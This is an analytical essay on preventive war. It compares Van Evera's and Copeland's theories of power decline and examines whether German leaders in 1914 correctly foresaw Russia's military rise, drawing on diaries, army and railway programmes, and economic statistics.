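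War followed at once only in 1914. France and Prussia fought three years after 1867, while Britain did not attack France and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The examples therefore help to explain where ideas about windows come from, but governments often heard these ideas without acting on them. The examples do not explain why civilians sometimes accept the military's advice. Van Evera suggests that the danger is greatest in large, isolated or insecure states whose officers form a separate society.

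Van Evera acknowledges that this theory does not apply to many armed forces, perhaps most. From about 1980 to 2003, leading American officers such as Colin Powell were more reluctant to use force than civilian officials such as Paul Wolfowitz. Van Evera also finds little historical support for the cruder idea that soldiers cause wars because they make their living from them.

The preference for attack is the best-documented of these military beliefs. Van Evera (1984) argued that Europeans before 1914 increasingly expected attackers to win short, decisive wars, although repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways were strengthening defence. August von Keim, who founded the German Army League, called the offensive "the only way of insuring victory". Anyone who believed this would see windows in even small changes in the balance of forces. This evidence is stronger than most because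 historians can check what the weapons did without guessing about a future that never came. But it comes mainly from one period, and it concerns the ease of conquest, not the growth of a rival's power.

Planners may also assume the worst about a rival's strength. Lebow found that in July 1914 Russian, German and French leaders each exaggerated how far their opponents had mobilised, and overreacted. But intelligence services make the opposite mistake too. Van Evera notes that British intelligence underestimated Germany's military effort in the early years of Hitler's rearmament, when a pessimistic estimate would have been most useful.

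Leaders would also see false windows if, as Levy suggests, they judged how far a rival would rise by how fast it was rising. But the evidence that this has caused wars is thin. The German army in 1914 and the Japanese navy in 1941 were looking mainly at military programmes that their rivals had already planned or begun. Their forecasts could still be wrong if the programmes fell behind or the ships and divisions mattered less than expected, but projecting past growth forward was not the main source of error. Tessman and his colleagues find that leaders are slow to revise their estimates, which suggests they would at first miss a rival's growth rather than exaggerate it.

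Strong states sometimes fail to recognize a rising challenger. In *Power transition in process*, Duan asks why dominant powers so often fail to stop challengers from emerging. One reason is that a rising state may accommodate the stronger power while the rising state is still weak, which makes it hard to identify as a challenger. Van Evera describes the same concealment. This suggests that leaders who look for rising enemies may overlook the rivals with the most to hide and overreact to those that make their ambitions obvious.

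## Does dynamic differentials theory show that declining powers read their decline accurately?

Dynamic differentials theory explains why a government that expects its state to decline might start a major war. The explanation works whether or not the expectation is correct. Dale Copeland, who devised the theory, mostly thinks the leaders he studies were right, but he has much better evidence of what they feared than of what would have happened to their states.

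Copeland set out the theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He defines a major war as one that all the great powers fight at full intensity and that some of them may not survive. The definition excludes large wars between two states, such as the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05.

### Who starts a major war

Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the strongest military power, once its leaders expect it to decline. A rising state gains by waiting, even if it wants prestige rather than safety, and a weak state would probably lose the war. Copeland assumes that the declining power's leaders are rational, want only security, and cannot be sure what other states will want in the future.

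The "dynamic differential" is the gap in military power between the great powers and the direction in which leaders expect that gap to move. Copeland also considers the economic and potential power that underlie military power. Economic power is a state's total output, and potential power is whatever could later become output, such as population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

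A state can lead in military power but lag in economic and potential power. Copeland thinks Germany was in this position before both world wars. It had the strongest army in Europe, but Russia had far more people and land. Such a state has particular reason to worry, because its rival has more resources and can outbuild it in a long arms race.

In *Another Realist Reading of the Origins of Major War*, a review for a Chinese journal, Wei Zongyou (2002) describes how Copeland distinguishes deep decline from temporary setbacks. Decline is deep when a state's economy and technology stagnate compared with those of its rivals, or when its army is strong but its economic base is inferior. A state may fall behind temporarily because a rival has done well in an arms race or found new allies. Copeland calls this a power oscillation, and he expects it to produce crises more often than wars because the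 state can still hope to correct it.

The number of great powers matters too. Where there are several, an attacker may have to fight a coalition, so Copeland expects a declining state to start a major war only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others. Where there are only two, no third state is strong enough to change the outcome, so a declining state may attack when it is about equal to its rival or even slightly weaker. Copeland uses this to explain why Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs went to war when they were closely matched. But if the attacker can be stronger, equal or slightly weaker, the balance of power rules out very little, so in these cases the theory depends almost entirely on showing that one side expected to decline.

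### War or a harder line

In Copeland's theory, leaders can also take a harder line short of war by arming faster, tightening their alliances or forcing a crisis to win concessions. They weigh the chance that this will stop the decline against the risk that it will start an unintended war.

Suppose the leaders care only about whether their state survives. They think it has a 60 per cent chance if they do nothing and a 70 per cent chance if they start a war now. They could instead take a harder line, which has a 10 per cent risk of sliding into war. If taking that line without war would stop the decline and raise the chance of survival to 90 per cent, the overall chance of survival is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 88 per cent. If the decline would continue anyway, the overall chance is only 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 = 61 per cent.

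| Policy | Chance of survival if a harder line can stop the decline | Chance of survival if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Harder line | 88% | 61% |
| War now | 70% | 70% |

This is why Copeland says that decline must look unavoidable as well as deep before a rational government chooses war. In the example, leaders who wrongly believe that nothing can stop their decline will choose a war that gives them a 70 per cent chance of survival over a policy that would have given them 88 per cent. Historians cannot check that belief just by counting the rival's factories, because it concerns policies that the government never tried.

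### How Copeland finds out what leaders expected

Copeland examines thirteen cases. Seven are wars before 1900, from Sparta and Athens to Napoleon. The others are the two world wars, the start of the Cold War, two crises over Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis. He studies the twentieth-century cases closely, using British, French, German, Austrian and American archives, and covers the seven earlier wars in a single chapter. He finds that a great power in decline brought on every one of the wars, and that the state that foresaw its own decline brought on the main early Cold War crises.

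Copeland's method is to read what officials told one another and work out which outcomes they preferred. His best-known example is July 1914, which Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debated at length in *New Light on 1914?*. The historian Marc Trachtenberg agreed that Germany's leaders feared Russia's growth, but thought they had only risked a general war in the hope of winning a smaller one. Copeland thinks they wanted the general war. He set out the difference by ranking the outcomes from best to worst.

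| Rank | Germany's preferences according to Trachtenberg, as Copeland reconstructs them | Germany's preferences according to Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | War confined to the Balkans | Continental war with Austrian support |
| 2 | Negotiated peace | War confined to the Balkans |
| 3 | Existing peace | Negotiated peace |
| 4 | Continental war with Austrian support | Existing peace |
| 5 | Continental war without Austrian support | Continental war without Austrian support |

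Copeland's evidence includes the diary of Kurt Riezler, private secretary to the German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg. On 6 July Riezler recorded Bethmann saying that "the future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows". Bethmann also expected a general war to overturn the existing order whatever its outcome, which makes it hard to argue that he wanted war to calm unrest at home. Two days later he said that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have a chance of splitting Russia from its partners. Copeland takes "still" to mean that war was the first choice. That is a lot to infer from one word, since Bethmann might have said the same thing if he expected war but did not want it.

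Germany's conduct is stronger evidence. In the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 it restrained Austria, although Russia had mobilised troops on the Austrian border. In July 1914 it urged Austria on. Copeland argues that Germany changed course because it had since finished its military preparations. On 1 August, Germany declared war on Russia while a settlement was still possible and weeks before it expected to fight the Russian army. Later that day, when it briefly seemed that Britain might keep France out of the war, the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back down as well.

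This is good evidence that Moltke, at least, did not want a settlement by then, but weaker evidence of his reasons. Trachtenberg points out that French and Russian officials also talked of fighting sooner rather than later. Copeland replies that these officials had come to think war was unavoidable because Germany wanted it. Before that, he says, they had preferred peace because Russia's army and railways would not be ready until 1917. In his view, a preventive attacker could keep the peace but chooses war because peace would leave it weaker, which is different from wanting to fight a seemingly inevitable war on good terms.

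The distinction helps separate Germany from France, but it fits some of Copeland's own evidence badly. In February 1913 Moltke wrote to his Austrian counterpart that a European war "must come sooner or later". By Copeland's definition, a man who believed that was not thinking preventively. Levy's broader account of the preventive motivation avoids this problem because it includes the expected likelihood of a later war among the things that strengthen the motive.

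### Were the expectations correct?

Copeland's wording is inconsistent on whether leaders read decline accurately. He writes that major war becomes more likely when leaders see decline as deep and inevitable, which is a claim about their beliefs. But he also writes that German leaders did not start either world war until they "saw that Germany was declining", which assumes that it was.

Copeland's assumption that leaders are rational does not imply that they read their decline accurately. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016), a discussion of his second book, he replied that he assumes leaders choose sensibly given the information they have. In Jervis's terms, their forecasts would then be reasonable but not necessarily correct. Copeland also said that he can relax the assumption when a case does not fit it, for example if short-sighted leaders rushed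 into a preventive war too early. His theory therefore allows for governments that misjudged their decline.

To show that leaders forecast their states' decline correctly, Copeland would need measures of power that do not come from those leaders. He has such measures for only part of his argument.

| Claim about Germany | Main evidence | Independent of its leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| It was the strongest military power | Scholars' estimates of relative strength | Yes |
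| Russia had greater potential | Population and territory | Yes, but crude |
| Its leaders expected deep decline | Diaries, letters and records of meetings | No |
| Nothing short of war could stop the decline | Mostly the leaders' own judgement | Mostly no |

The estimates of military strength are the firmest part of Copeland's evidence. He cites work by Jacek Kugler and William Domke, who found that Germany was almost as strong as Britain, France and Russia combined in 1914, and almost twice as strong as Britain and France combined in 1939–40. Kugler helped to develop power transition theory, which Copeland rejects, so these figures were not produced to help Copeland's case. But they measure Germany's strength when it went to war, not how strong it would have been five or ten years later.

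As evidence about the future, Copeland notes that Russia in 1914 had three times Germany's population and forty times its territory, and that French money was helping it to grow. These facts make it plausible that Russia would one day be stronger than Germany, but they do not show when. Russia had already been much larger for decades without becoming the stronger military power. To test the forecast, historians need to know how quickly Russia was turning its size into trained soldiers, guns and railways.

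Potential power is also hard to measure consistently. In 2000 Copeland judged that China was still far behind the United States in both potential and military power. According to Wei, one reason Copeland gave was that China had too many people for its resources. So a large population counted in Russia's favour but against China. The difference may be justified, since a poor and crowded country can find it hard to invest, but Russia in 1914 was poor too. If scholars need this much judgement to assess a rival's potential, leaders could easily have misjudged it, and a historian who already knows whom they feared could easily agree with them.

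Scholars disagree about which states were declining. Copeland counts Germany in 1939 as a declining power because its leaders expected Russia to outgrow it, while Monteiro and Debs count it as a rising one. Germany's strength had grown rapidly under Hitler, so whether it counts as declining depends on which measure scholars use and how far ahead they look.

Critics have also questioned what Germany's leaders thought a stronger Russia would do. In the 2017 debate the historian Stephen Schuker argued that they had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. He thought a vague threat at some unknown date could not justify calling the war preventive. Copeland's theory does not require such intelligence, because it assumes that leaders can never be sure of a rival's future intentions. Jervis thought German fears were not unreasonable, but that Germany might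 have found better policies for dealing with them.

Jervis's view seems the most convincing. All states are uncertain about one another's future intentions, yet most do not attack their growing neighbours. Whether a danger justifies a war depends on how likely it is, which we cannot learn from Copeland's theory.

Trachtenberg argued that Britain would probably have stayed out of the war if Germany had not invaded France or Belgium, yet Germany's war plan almost guaranteed a war with Russia, France and Britain together. He thought this strategy made little sense even as power politics. A government that planned this badly may also have been a poor judge of how strong Russia would become.

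Reviewers generally admired the 2000 book. William Reed (2001), in the *American Political Science Review*, called its diagnosis and prescription "substantially correct", but said it offered only "some evidence" for the link between power gaps and major war. Wei praised its research but doubted readers would accept that German fear of Russia was the main cause of both world wars.

### Expected losses of trade

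In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland added another source of decline. Great powers depend on foreign markets and raw materials, and he argues that this dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue and can lead to war when they expect to lose it. Leaders can be pessimistic about future trade even when current trade is high, as he thinks German leaders were before 1914.

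Copeland illustrates this with a state whose output is 100 without trade and 110 with it. Because the state has specialised, losing its trade would cut output to 85, so it has 25 units at stake even though it gained only 10. Patrick Shea, one of the book's reviewers, objected that such a state could adapt and return to 100 in time. Copeland answered that this might take five years, during which its rivals could have grown to between 115 and 130, so the state would still have declined relative to them. But this answer depends on another forecast, about how fast the rivals will grow.

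Shea also complained that the statistical studies Copeland cites contain no measure of expected trade. Copeland agreed that an accurate measure is impossible, since nobody surveyed these leaders and most of them are dead. Tariffs can serve as a rough guide, but in the end he relies on documents. This is a sensible way to find out what leaders expected, but it cannot show whether they were right unless someone compares their expectations with what later happened to trade.

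Copeland makes such a comparison, almost by accident, in replying to Shea, who asked why Japan had not attacked the United States before trade collapsed in the 1930s. Copeland answered that before 1929 nobody foresaw the collapse, so Japan's expectations were still favourable. In other words, Japanese leaders forecast wrongly, and the theory explains their peaceful behaviour just as well as if they had been right. They were too optimistic, the opposite of the error that worries Van Evera.

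Copeland argues that Japan's leaders chose war in 1941 when they became convinced that the United States would not lift its oil embargo, and that they were right about the embargo. But he also thinks Roosevelt kept it in place because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union. If so, Japan's forecast was accurate partly because of its own plans.

Richard Maass, another reviewer, doubted that Japan was trying to avoid decline. Its leaders had wanted to dominate Manchuria for half a century, and Maass argued that fear of decline is hard to tell apart from a wish to expand. Copeland's reply dealt mostly with other matters. The objection is serious because a state that feels secure only when it dominates its region will see almost any successful resistance as decline.

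Benjamin Fordham made the sharpest criticism. Copeland had studied 40 periods of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991 and concluded that trade expectations helped to explain 26 of them. Fordham argued that nobody could examine so many cases properly, and that Copeland had dismissed some in a few sentences. He also objected that Copeland had left out relationships that stayed peaceful, such as Britain's with the United States after the Venezuelan border crisis of 1895–96.

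Copeland replied that he treated briefly only the cases that had little to do with trade, and that in those he accepted historians' usual view, which often counted against his theory. He also included cases in which a long rivalry ended. This answers part of the criticism, but his cases still leave out states that expected to lose trade and never came close to war. The figure of 26 is the number of times expectations helped to explain a decision, and it doesn't measure whether those expectations proved correct.

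Copeland's records show Japanese leaders debating strategy, with little mention of domestic politics. Fordham suggested that politics may already have influenced who took part in those debates, since assassinations had helped to remove more moderate men. Copeland answered that opinion in the government remained divided in 1941 and that those who wanted a deal prevailed through three rounds of talks. But leaders can disagree about tactics and still share a gloomy view of the future. If a political system promotes pessimists, the government as a whole may exaggerate its decline even if each leader reasons carefully from what he believes.

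Copeland's *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024) applies these ideas to American foreign policy from the Revolution to the rise of China. He now calls his approach dynamic realism. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, it gives more weight to a dilemma already present in his earlier work. A state may need to expand its economic reach to guard against future threats, but doing so may create those threats. The Independent Institute's review says that Copeland does not expect one theory to explain everything, and that he separates the factors that drive a conflict from those that only speed it up, reinforce it or hold it back.

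This makes decline look less fixed than it did in the 2000 book. A government cannot do much about a rival's population or territory, but it may be able to persuade a trading partner to keep its markets open. Copeland's advice on China has shifted in the same direction. According to Wei, in 2000 he recommended engagement while China was weak and containment if it grew strong enough to threaten American dominance. In 2024, with China much stronger, he advised the United States to combine military deterrence with continued trade, and warned that trying to contain China's whole economy could push it towards war.

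The new book does less to answer Fordham's concern about domestic politics. The historian Jeremy Black praised it but thought Copeland should have looked harder at the sectional interests behind claims about the national interest. For example, Copeland traces the American Revolution to colonial merchants' worsening expectations of trade. The merchants may have judged their own prospects correctly, but that would not show that the colonies as a whole were about to decline.

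### Where Copeland and Van Evera disagree

Copeland and Van Evera agree that fear of decline has driven leaders to war. But Van Evera thinks the real distribution of power usually gives states good reasons to avoid aggression, while Copeland thinks it can push sensible leaders into war.

Copeland and Van Evera disagree partly because they measure different things. Copeland compares totals of power, which Van Evera thinks explain little unless they change who can conquer whom. Suppose a rival overtook a state on all three of Copeland's measures but still could not conquer it. Copeland would say the state had declined, Van Evera would say there had been no window, and both would be right in their own terms.

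Van Evera and Copeland also judge defeat differently. Van Evera takes Germany's defeat after 1939 as a sign that its window was too small, while Copeland stresses how close Germany came to winning. They could both accept that Germany's relative position was going to worsen and that attacking was still a disastrous response.

Copeland mainly asks which state will start a major war and when, and he can answer this by showing what leaders believed. Van Evera wants to correct leaders' false beliefs, so he has to show that they were false. Much of their evidence is therefore compatible. For example, a diary entry in which a chancellor despairs of Russia's growth supports both arguments equally.

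Van Evera and Copeland disagree most directly about 1914. Van Evera says that Germany's window was unreal, while Copeland says that Germany was in fact declining. Figures showing that Russia was about to have a larger army and better railways would support Copeland's claim of decline. Refuting Van Evera would also require evidence that Russia could have used that army to defeat Germany or force it to give up something vital.

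## Was Germany right in 1914 that Russia was about to overtake it?

German leaders were right that Russia would soon have a much larger army and would be able to mobilize almost as fast as Germany. They had weaker grounds for thinking that Russia would attack them, or that a war in 1914 was the best way to deal with the danger.

### What German leaders feared

In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told a high-level meeting that "war is inevitable, and the sooner the better". *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914* (Moran, 2002) reports that most of those present agreed but did little, because they thought the time was not yet right. In 1914 Moltke estimated that Russia still needed "two or three years" to develop the railways that would defeat Germany's war plan.

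Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled a talk with Moltke in the late spring of 1914. Moltke said that once Russia had finished arming he would not know how to cope with it, and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning. Jagow wrote this down after the war, so the wording is uncertain. But on 18 July 1914 he himself wrote to the German ambassador in London that in a few years Russia would have its new railways and its Baltic fleet and would crush Germany by sheer numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not run away if a fight came.

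Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, was gloomier and less precise. He had returned from a visit to Russia in 1912 impressed by its size and resources. He is said to have doubted whether it was worth planting trees on his estate east of Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Later in the war he admitted that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war, and blamed generals who had told him that Germany could avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

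Moltke's forecast is more useful than Bethmann's because it concerned particular railways and regiments and included a date, while Bethmann's was closer to a general feeling.

Some prominent Germans thought Germany would gain by waiting. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes reportedly said in 1911 that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. He dismissed the French and the British as competitors and did not mention Russia. In June 1914 the Kaiser, worried about Russian railways, asked the Hamburg banker Max Warburg whether it might be better to attack than to wait. Warburg recalled answering that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. Both remarks come from memoirs published long afterwards, when people had reason to be proud of having given such advice.

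German leaders who feared Russia were still optimistic about Britain. Van Evera quotes Bethmann's hope that "Germany's growing strength" would lead the British to give up the balance of power and settle peacefully. In February 1914 Jagow expected the German fleet to make Britain think twice about protecting France. The government therefore believed it was losing ground to Russia and gaining on Britain, and its policy depended on which rival it was considering.

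### What the measurements show

Russia's plan to expand its army, the Great Programme, became law in the early summer of 1914. By 1917 it would have enlarged the peacetime army by about 40 per cent, or some 480,000 men, making it more than twice the size of Germany's. It would also have given the army more artillery. France had agreed to let Russia borrow up to 500 million francs a year for five years to build railways, on the understanding that some of them would carry troops through Russian Poland to the German frontier.

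Russia's railways mattered as much as the size of its army. Norman Stone writes in *The Eastern Front* (1975) that the Russians planned to be able, by 1917, to have nearly a hundred divisions ready within eighteen days of mobilising. That would put them only three days behind the Germans, compared with a month in 1914.

Almost none of the planned extra soldiers were in the army when the war began. Russia was short of trained officers and sergeants, and French lenders could have become unwilling to keep lending. But the Russian state could afford much of the programme. Its revenue had risen from about 2 billion roubles in 1905 to 3.4 billion in 1913, though more than a quarter of that came from its monopoly on vodka. Even if the programme had finished two years late and a third smaller, the Russian army would have grown substantially.

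Germany and France were also expanding their armies. In 1913 Germany added about 136,000 men, the largest peacetime increase in its history, and paid for it partly with a special levy on wealth. France lengthened military service from two years to three. But the long-term threat to Germany came from Russia, because France had little room to grow. France had 40 million people to Germany's 65 million and already conscripted most of its fit young men. Elections in spring 1914 also returned many deputies who wanted to repeal the three-year law.

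According to the economic historian Adam Tooze, some in his field concluded that economics had no significant role in explaining the July crisis. Their figures are useful here partly because nobody compiled them to prove Moltke right or wrong. The table uses Angus Maddison's estimates of total output, Paul Bairoch's of manufacturing, and steel figures from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

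| Measure | Germany | Russia | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output, 1900–13 | 46% | 51% | 24% |
| Output per person in 1913 (Germany = 100) | 100 | 41 | 96 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 and 1913 | 13.2%, 14.8% | 8.8%, 8.2% | 6.8%, 6.1% |
| Steel output in millions of tons, 1900 and 1913 | 6.3, 17.6 | 2.2, 4.8 | 1.5, 4.6 |

By Maddison's estimates, which cover the territory that later became the Soviet Union, Russia's total output was almost equal to Germany's in 1913. If both had kept growing at their prewar rates, Russia would have moved ahead in the early 1920s. This supports Bethmann less strongly than it appears to, because the lead would have come from population. Output per person grew slightly faster in Germany, so the average Russian was no closer to the average German's output in 1913 than in 1900. A poor country has to spend most of what it produces on feeding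 its people, which leaves less for weapons.

Russia was falling further behind Germany in heavy industry. Germany made about three times as much steel as Russia in 1900 and almost four times as much in 1913. By then it made slightly more than Russia, France and Britain combined. Stinnes was therefore right about industry, although Moltke was right about divisions.

Other governments were as impressed by Russia as Germany was. William Wohlforth (1987), in *The Perception of Power*, compared European statesmen's estimates of Russian strength with the statistics scholars normally use. The estimates swung far more than the statistics. Statesmen rated Russia very low after Japan defeated it in 1905, but by 1914 many saw it as a coming giant. Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought Russia was growing so powerful that Britain had to do almost anything to keep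 its friendship.

Nicolson had no wish to justify a German attack, so this agreement makes it unlikely that German leaders invented Russia's rise to suit themselves. But the estimates could still have been wrong, because everyone was watching the same quick recovery from the same defeat, and such growth rarely lasts. If European governments had underrated Russia in 1906, some of the growth they saw by 1914 came from correcting that mistake.

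### Why a faster Russian army looked fatal

Russia's growth looked like such an immediate danger because of the German war plan. A growing neighbour does not normally threaten a country with destruction within three years.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Under the plan drawn up by Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, it would send nearly all its forces against France first, win in about six weeks, and then move them east by rail. In 1914 seven German armies went west and one stayed in East Prussia. Moran explains that the plan relied on Russian inefficiency, because Germany could leave its eastern provinces almost undefended only while Russia was slow to assemble its army.

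Germany's only plan was to beat France before Russia could gather its army, and it had just enough time if Russia needed six weeks. If Russia needed only eighteen days, a full-strength Russian army could advance on Berlin for more than three weeks while most of the German army was still in France. Faster mobilization by rail would therefore be enough to ruin the plan, even if the Russian army was no better and not much bigger than before.

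The Schlieffen Plan was Germany's only war plan in 1914 because Moltke's General Staff had stopped updating the alternative, a main attack on Russia, in 1913. Decades earlier his uncle, the elder Moltke, had intended to stay on the defensive against France and make limited attacks in the east. An army deployed that way would have had far less to fear from better Russian railways. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee therefore traces Germany's motive for preventive war against Russia to the Schlieffen Plan itself.

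*The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (The American Interest, 2014) says Germany had to fight a short war because it lacked the economic strength for a long one, especially if Britain joined its enemies. Germany made plenty of steel, but it imported food and raw materials, which the British navy could stop at sea. A defensive strategy might have saved East Prussia but still left the country to starve. But Trachtenberg argued that Germany's plan for a quick victory made it likely that Britain would join the war against it.

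The belief that attackers have the advantage made the problem worse, and Van Evera shows that some officers held it for strange reasons. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, used arithmetic to argue that faster-firing guns favour the attacker. If two thousand men attack one thousand and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, the difference is ten thousand. He ignored the fact that defenders are usually behind cover while attackers have to advance towards them.

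The first month of the war was a rough test of Germany's fear. Two Russian armies invaded East Prussia in mid-August to help France, before they had finished assembling and sooner than the Germans had expected. The German commander panicked and proposed a long retreat. Moltke dismissed him and sent two corps from the western front, but before they arrived the outnumbered Germans had destroyed one of the Russian armies at Tannenberg. Speed and numbers alone were not enough for Russia to conquer even Germany's most exposed province. But these armies had been rushed into battle, and the forces planned for 1917 would have been larger and better supplied. In the same weeks the Russians badly beat Austria-Hungary, Germany's only important ally.

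### Would Russia have attacked later?

Levy and the historian William Mulligan (2017) examined the rising state in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target*. For several years Russia avoided war, as a rising state has reason to do. In 1909 it accepted Austria's annexation of Bosnia after Germany demanded that it do so. In late 1912 it pressed Serbia to give up its claim to an Adriatic port. In the winter of 1913–14, when a German general took command of Turkish troops in Constantinople, Russian ministers discussed using force against Turkey but decided not to risk a war with Germany.

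German leaders could reasonably expect Russia to be harder to deal with in later Balkan crises. When the Russian ministers met on 24 July 1914, the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, argued that past concessions had only encouraged Germany. The ministers knew that rearmament was unfinished, yet they agreed to support Serbia. If they would take that risk in 1914, they would hardly have been more accommodating in 1917 with rearmament complete.

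This does not mean that Russia would have invaded Germany, since its ambitions lay to the south, at the expense of Turkey and Austria-Hungary. In February 1914 senior Russian officials considered how to seize the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, which carried much of Russia's grain exports. They concluded that they lacked the means, and that an opportunity would probably come only during a general European war. That month Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, warned the tsar that Russia had nothing worth gaining from a war with Germany and that losing one would bring revolution.

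Moran concludes that Russia had little interest in attacking Germany and that nobody in Europe wanted war with Germany in 1914, which was obvious in Berlin. In his view, the German generals instead feared losing their freedom of action. Within a few years they would have had to give up bold offensives and adopt a more defensive posture.

If Moran is right, Germany mainly faced a closing window of opportunity. It was about to lose the ability to defeat its neighbours quickly, but many countries live safely without that ability. Germany was also somewhat vulnerable, because if it could no longer threaten France, it could do less to protect Austria-Hungary, which might then have lost influence or even broken up. That would have been a serious loss for Germany, but probably not a worse one than the war, and German leaders do not seem to have compared the two very carefully.

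### Everyone's favourite year

Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the great powers of continental Europe, not just Germany, saw 1914 as a favourable moment to fight. He argues that this shows the limits of rationalist explanations such as Fearon's.

Suppose Germany and Austria-Hungary have a 60 per cent chance of beating France and Russia in 1914 and a 40 per cent chance in 1917. France and Russia then have a 40 per cent chance in 1914 and a 60 per cent chance in 1917. If Germany is right to prefer war in 1914, France and Russia must be wrong to prefer it, unless the two sides care about different things.

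To some extent they did. According to SIWPS, Snyder's institute at Columbia University, he explains the paradox by how worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each government's calculations. Germany and France could both be right that a war starting in the Balkans suited them, because their allies, Austria-Hungary and Russia, would certainly fight in it. Austria-Hungary might have stayed out of a quarrel over Morocco. French leaders also had reason to doubt that parliament would keep the three-year law. Austria-Hungary was thinking about Serbia, which had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan wars of 1912–13.

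This explains how governments in both alliances could persuade themselves that 1914 was the better year to win a war, by concentrating on whichever comparison looked urgent. But it doesn't change the balance between the alliances, so 1914 could not have been the better year for both.

In Snyder and Levy's *Correspondence* (2015), subtitled *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?*, Levy questioned whether the paradox existed. The Great Programme strongly supports his doubts. Russian generals could see from its timetable that 1917 would be a far better year for war than 1914. Russian leaders were willing to fight in 1914 if Austria attacked Serbia, but a government can accept a war in a bad year because it dislikes the alternative more. On that reading, Russia and Germany agreed about the trend, and Germany alone among the larger powers had a clear military reason to hurry. Snyder's argument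 remains convincing for France and Austria-Hungary, whose reasons had less to do with the long-term balance.

### Why not in 1912 or 1913?

If Russia's growth caused the war, it should help explain why the war came when it did. Levy and Mulligan returned to this problem in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), which compares the July crisis with earlier crises that ended peacefully. In the winter of 1912–13, Serbia was already growing and Moltke already wanted war soon, but Germany held Austria-Hungary back.

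Part of the explanation is that Russia was gaining on Germany faster by 1914. Russia drew up the Great Programme in 1913, after Germany had announced its own army increase, and settled the railway loan that winter. Germany was also better prepared in 1914 than in 1912. Its enlarged army was nearly ready, and so was the widened Kiel Canal, which would let its newest battleships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. At the December 1912 meeting, Admiral Tirpitz had asked to delay war by eighteen months, partly so that the canal could be finished. A government looking for the best time to fight before its position worsened would expect that time to be 1914, so the peace of 1912–13 fits Copeland's account fairly well.

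But other things had also changed, some of them unrelated to Russian power. Early in 1913 Moltke advised his Austrian counterpart not to provoke Serbia yet because, as Moran recounts, Germany would struggle to "find an effective slogan" for a major war. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 supplied one. It also removed the most powerful opponent of war in Vienna, who had repeatedly argued against attacking Serbia for fear of a war with Russia. Austrian leaders had meanwhile lost faith in diplomacy after two years of conferences that left Serbia stronger. Russian leaders, who had restrained Serbia in 1912, were tired of giving way.

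Without the assassination, Germany would probably have stayed at peace in 1914, as it had in 1913. Fear of Russia made German leaders willing to risk war when a crisis came, but they did not create the crisis, and Austria-Hungary had its own reasons for wanting to fight Serbia.

John Vasquez goes further in *Was the First World War a Preventive War?* (2014) and doubts that the label fits at all. The behaviour of Germany's civilian leaders gives him some support. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory reply to Austria's ultimatum, decided there was no longer any reason for war, and suggested that the Austrians occupy Belgrade and stop there. Two nights later, after Britain had warned that it might not stay neutral, Bethmann urged Vienna to accept mediation. Leaders determined to fight Russia before 1917 should have welcomed the escalation instead of trying to limit it.

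Copeland treats Bethmann's appeals as an attempt to make Russia look guilty. That may be partly true, since Bethmann cared a lot about appearances, but it does not explain the Kaiser's note, which he wrote for his own foreign ministry. Moran's reading fits the evidence better. Germany wanted a confrontation in the Balkans that would split France from Russia, and it accepted a high risk of a continental war because its leaders thought such a war would only become harder to win. Moltke favored preventive war, while Bethmann and the Kaiser had a preventive motivation in Levy's sense, which made them reckless but did not keep them from wavering.

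### How good were the four judgements?

The German government was mostly right about the trend, leaving aside how far its own policy had driven its neighbours together. Moltke's date of 1916 or 1917 matched Russia's own plans. But the government mistook a forecast about soldiers and railways for one about power in general, when Germany was pulling ahead in industry and keeping pace in output per person.

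Germany was probably wrong about the consequences of being overtaken. A stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans and at the straits, and German leaders could reasonably expect to lose some disputes there. But they had no good evidence that Russia would invade Germany, and Durnovo's memorandum shows that at least one experienced conservative in St Petersburg thought a war with Germany would be madness.

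Germany had better alternatives to war than its leaders believed, including building a larger army. In late 1912 the General Staff asked for about 300,000 more men and got fewer than half of them, partly because the war minister feared that so large an army would need officers from social classes he considered unsuitable. Niall Ferguson (1994) argues in *Public Finance and National Security* that Germany spent a smaller share of its income on defence than France or Russia did, and that the obstacles to spending more were political. The separate German states guarded their right to tax income and property, and conservatives disliked paying taxes. The government could still have promoted middle-class officers and raised taxes, but it was more willing to risk a European war. More German soldiers might have led Russia to enlarge its programme again, but Germany could have kept up for a long time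 because it produced almost four times as much steel as Russia.

Germany could also have changed its war plan. Between 1914 and 1918, German troops in trenches held off French and British attacks for years, which suggests that a smaller force could have guarded the short French frontier while the rest faced Russia. German generals could not have known this for certain in 1914, but they had seen what entrenched riflemen and machine guns did to attackers in South Africa and Manchuria.

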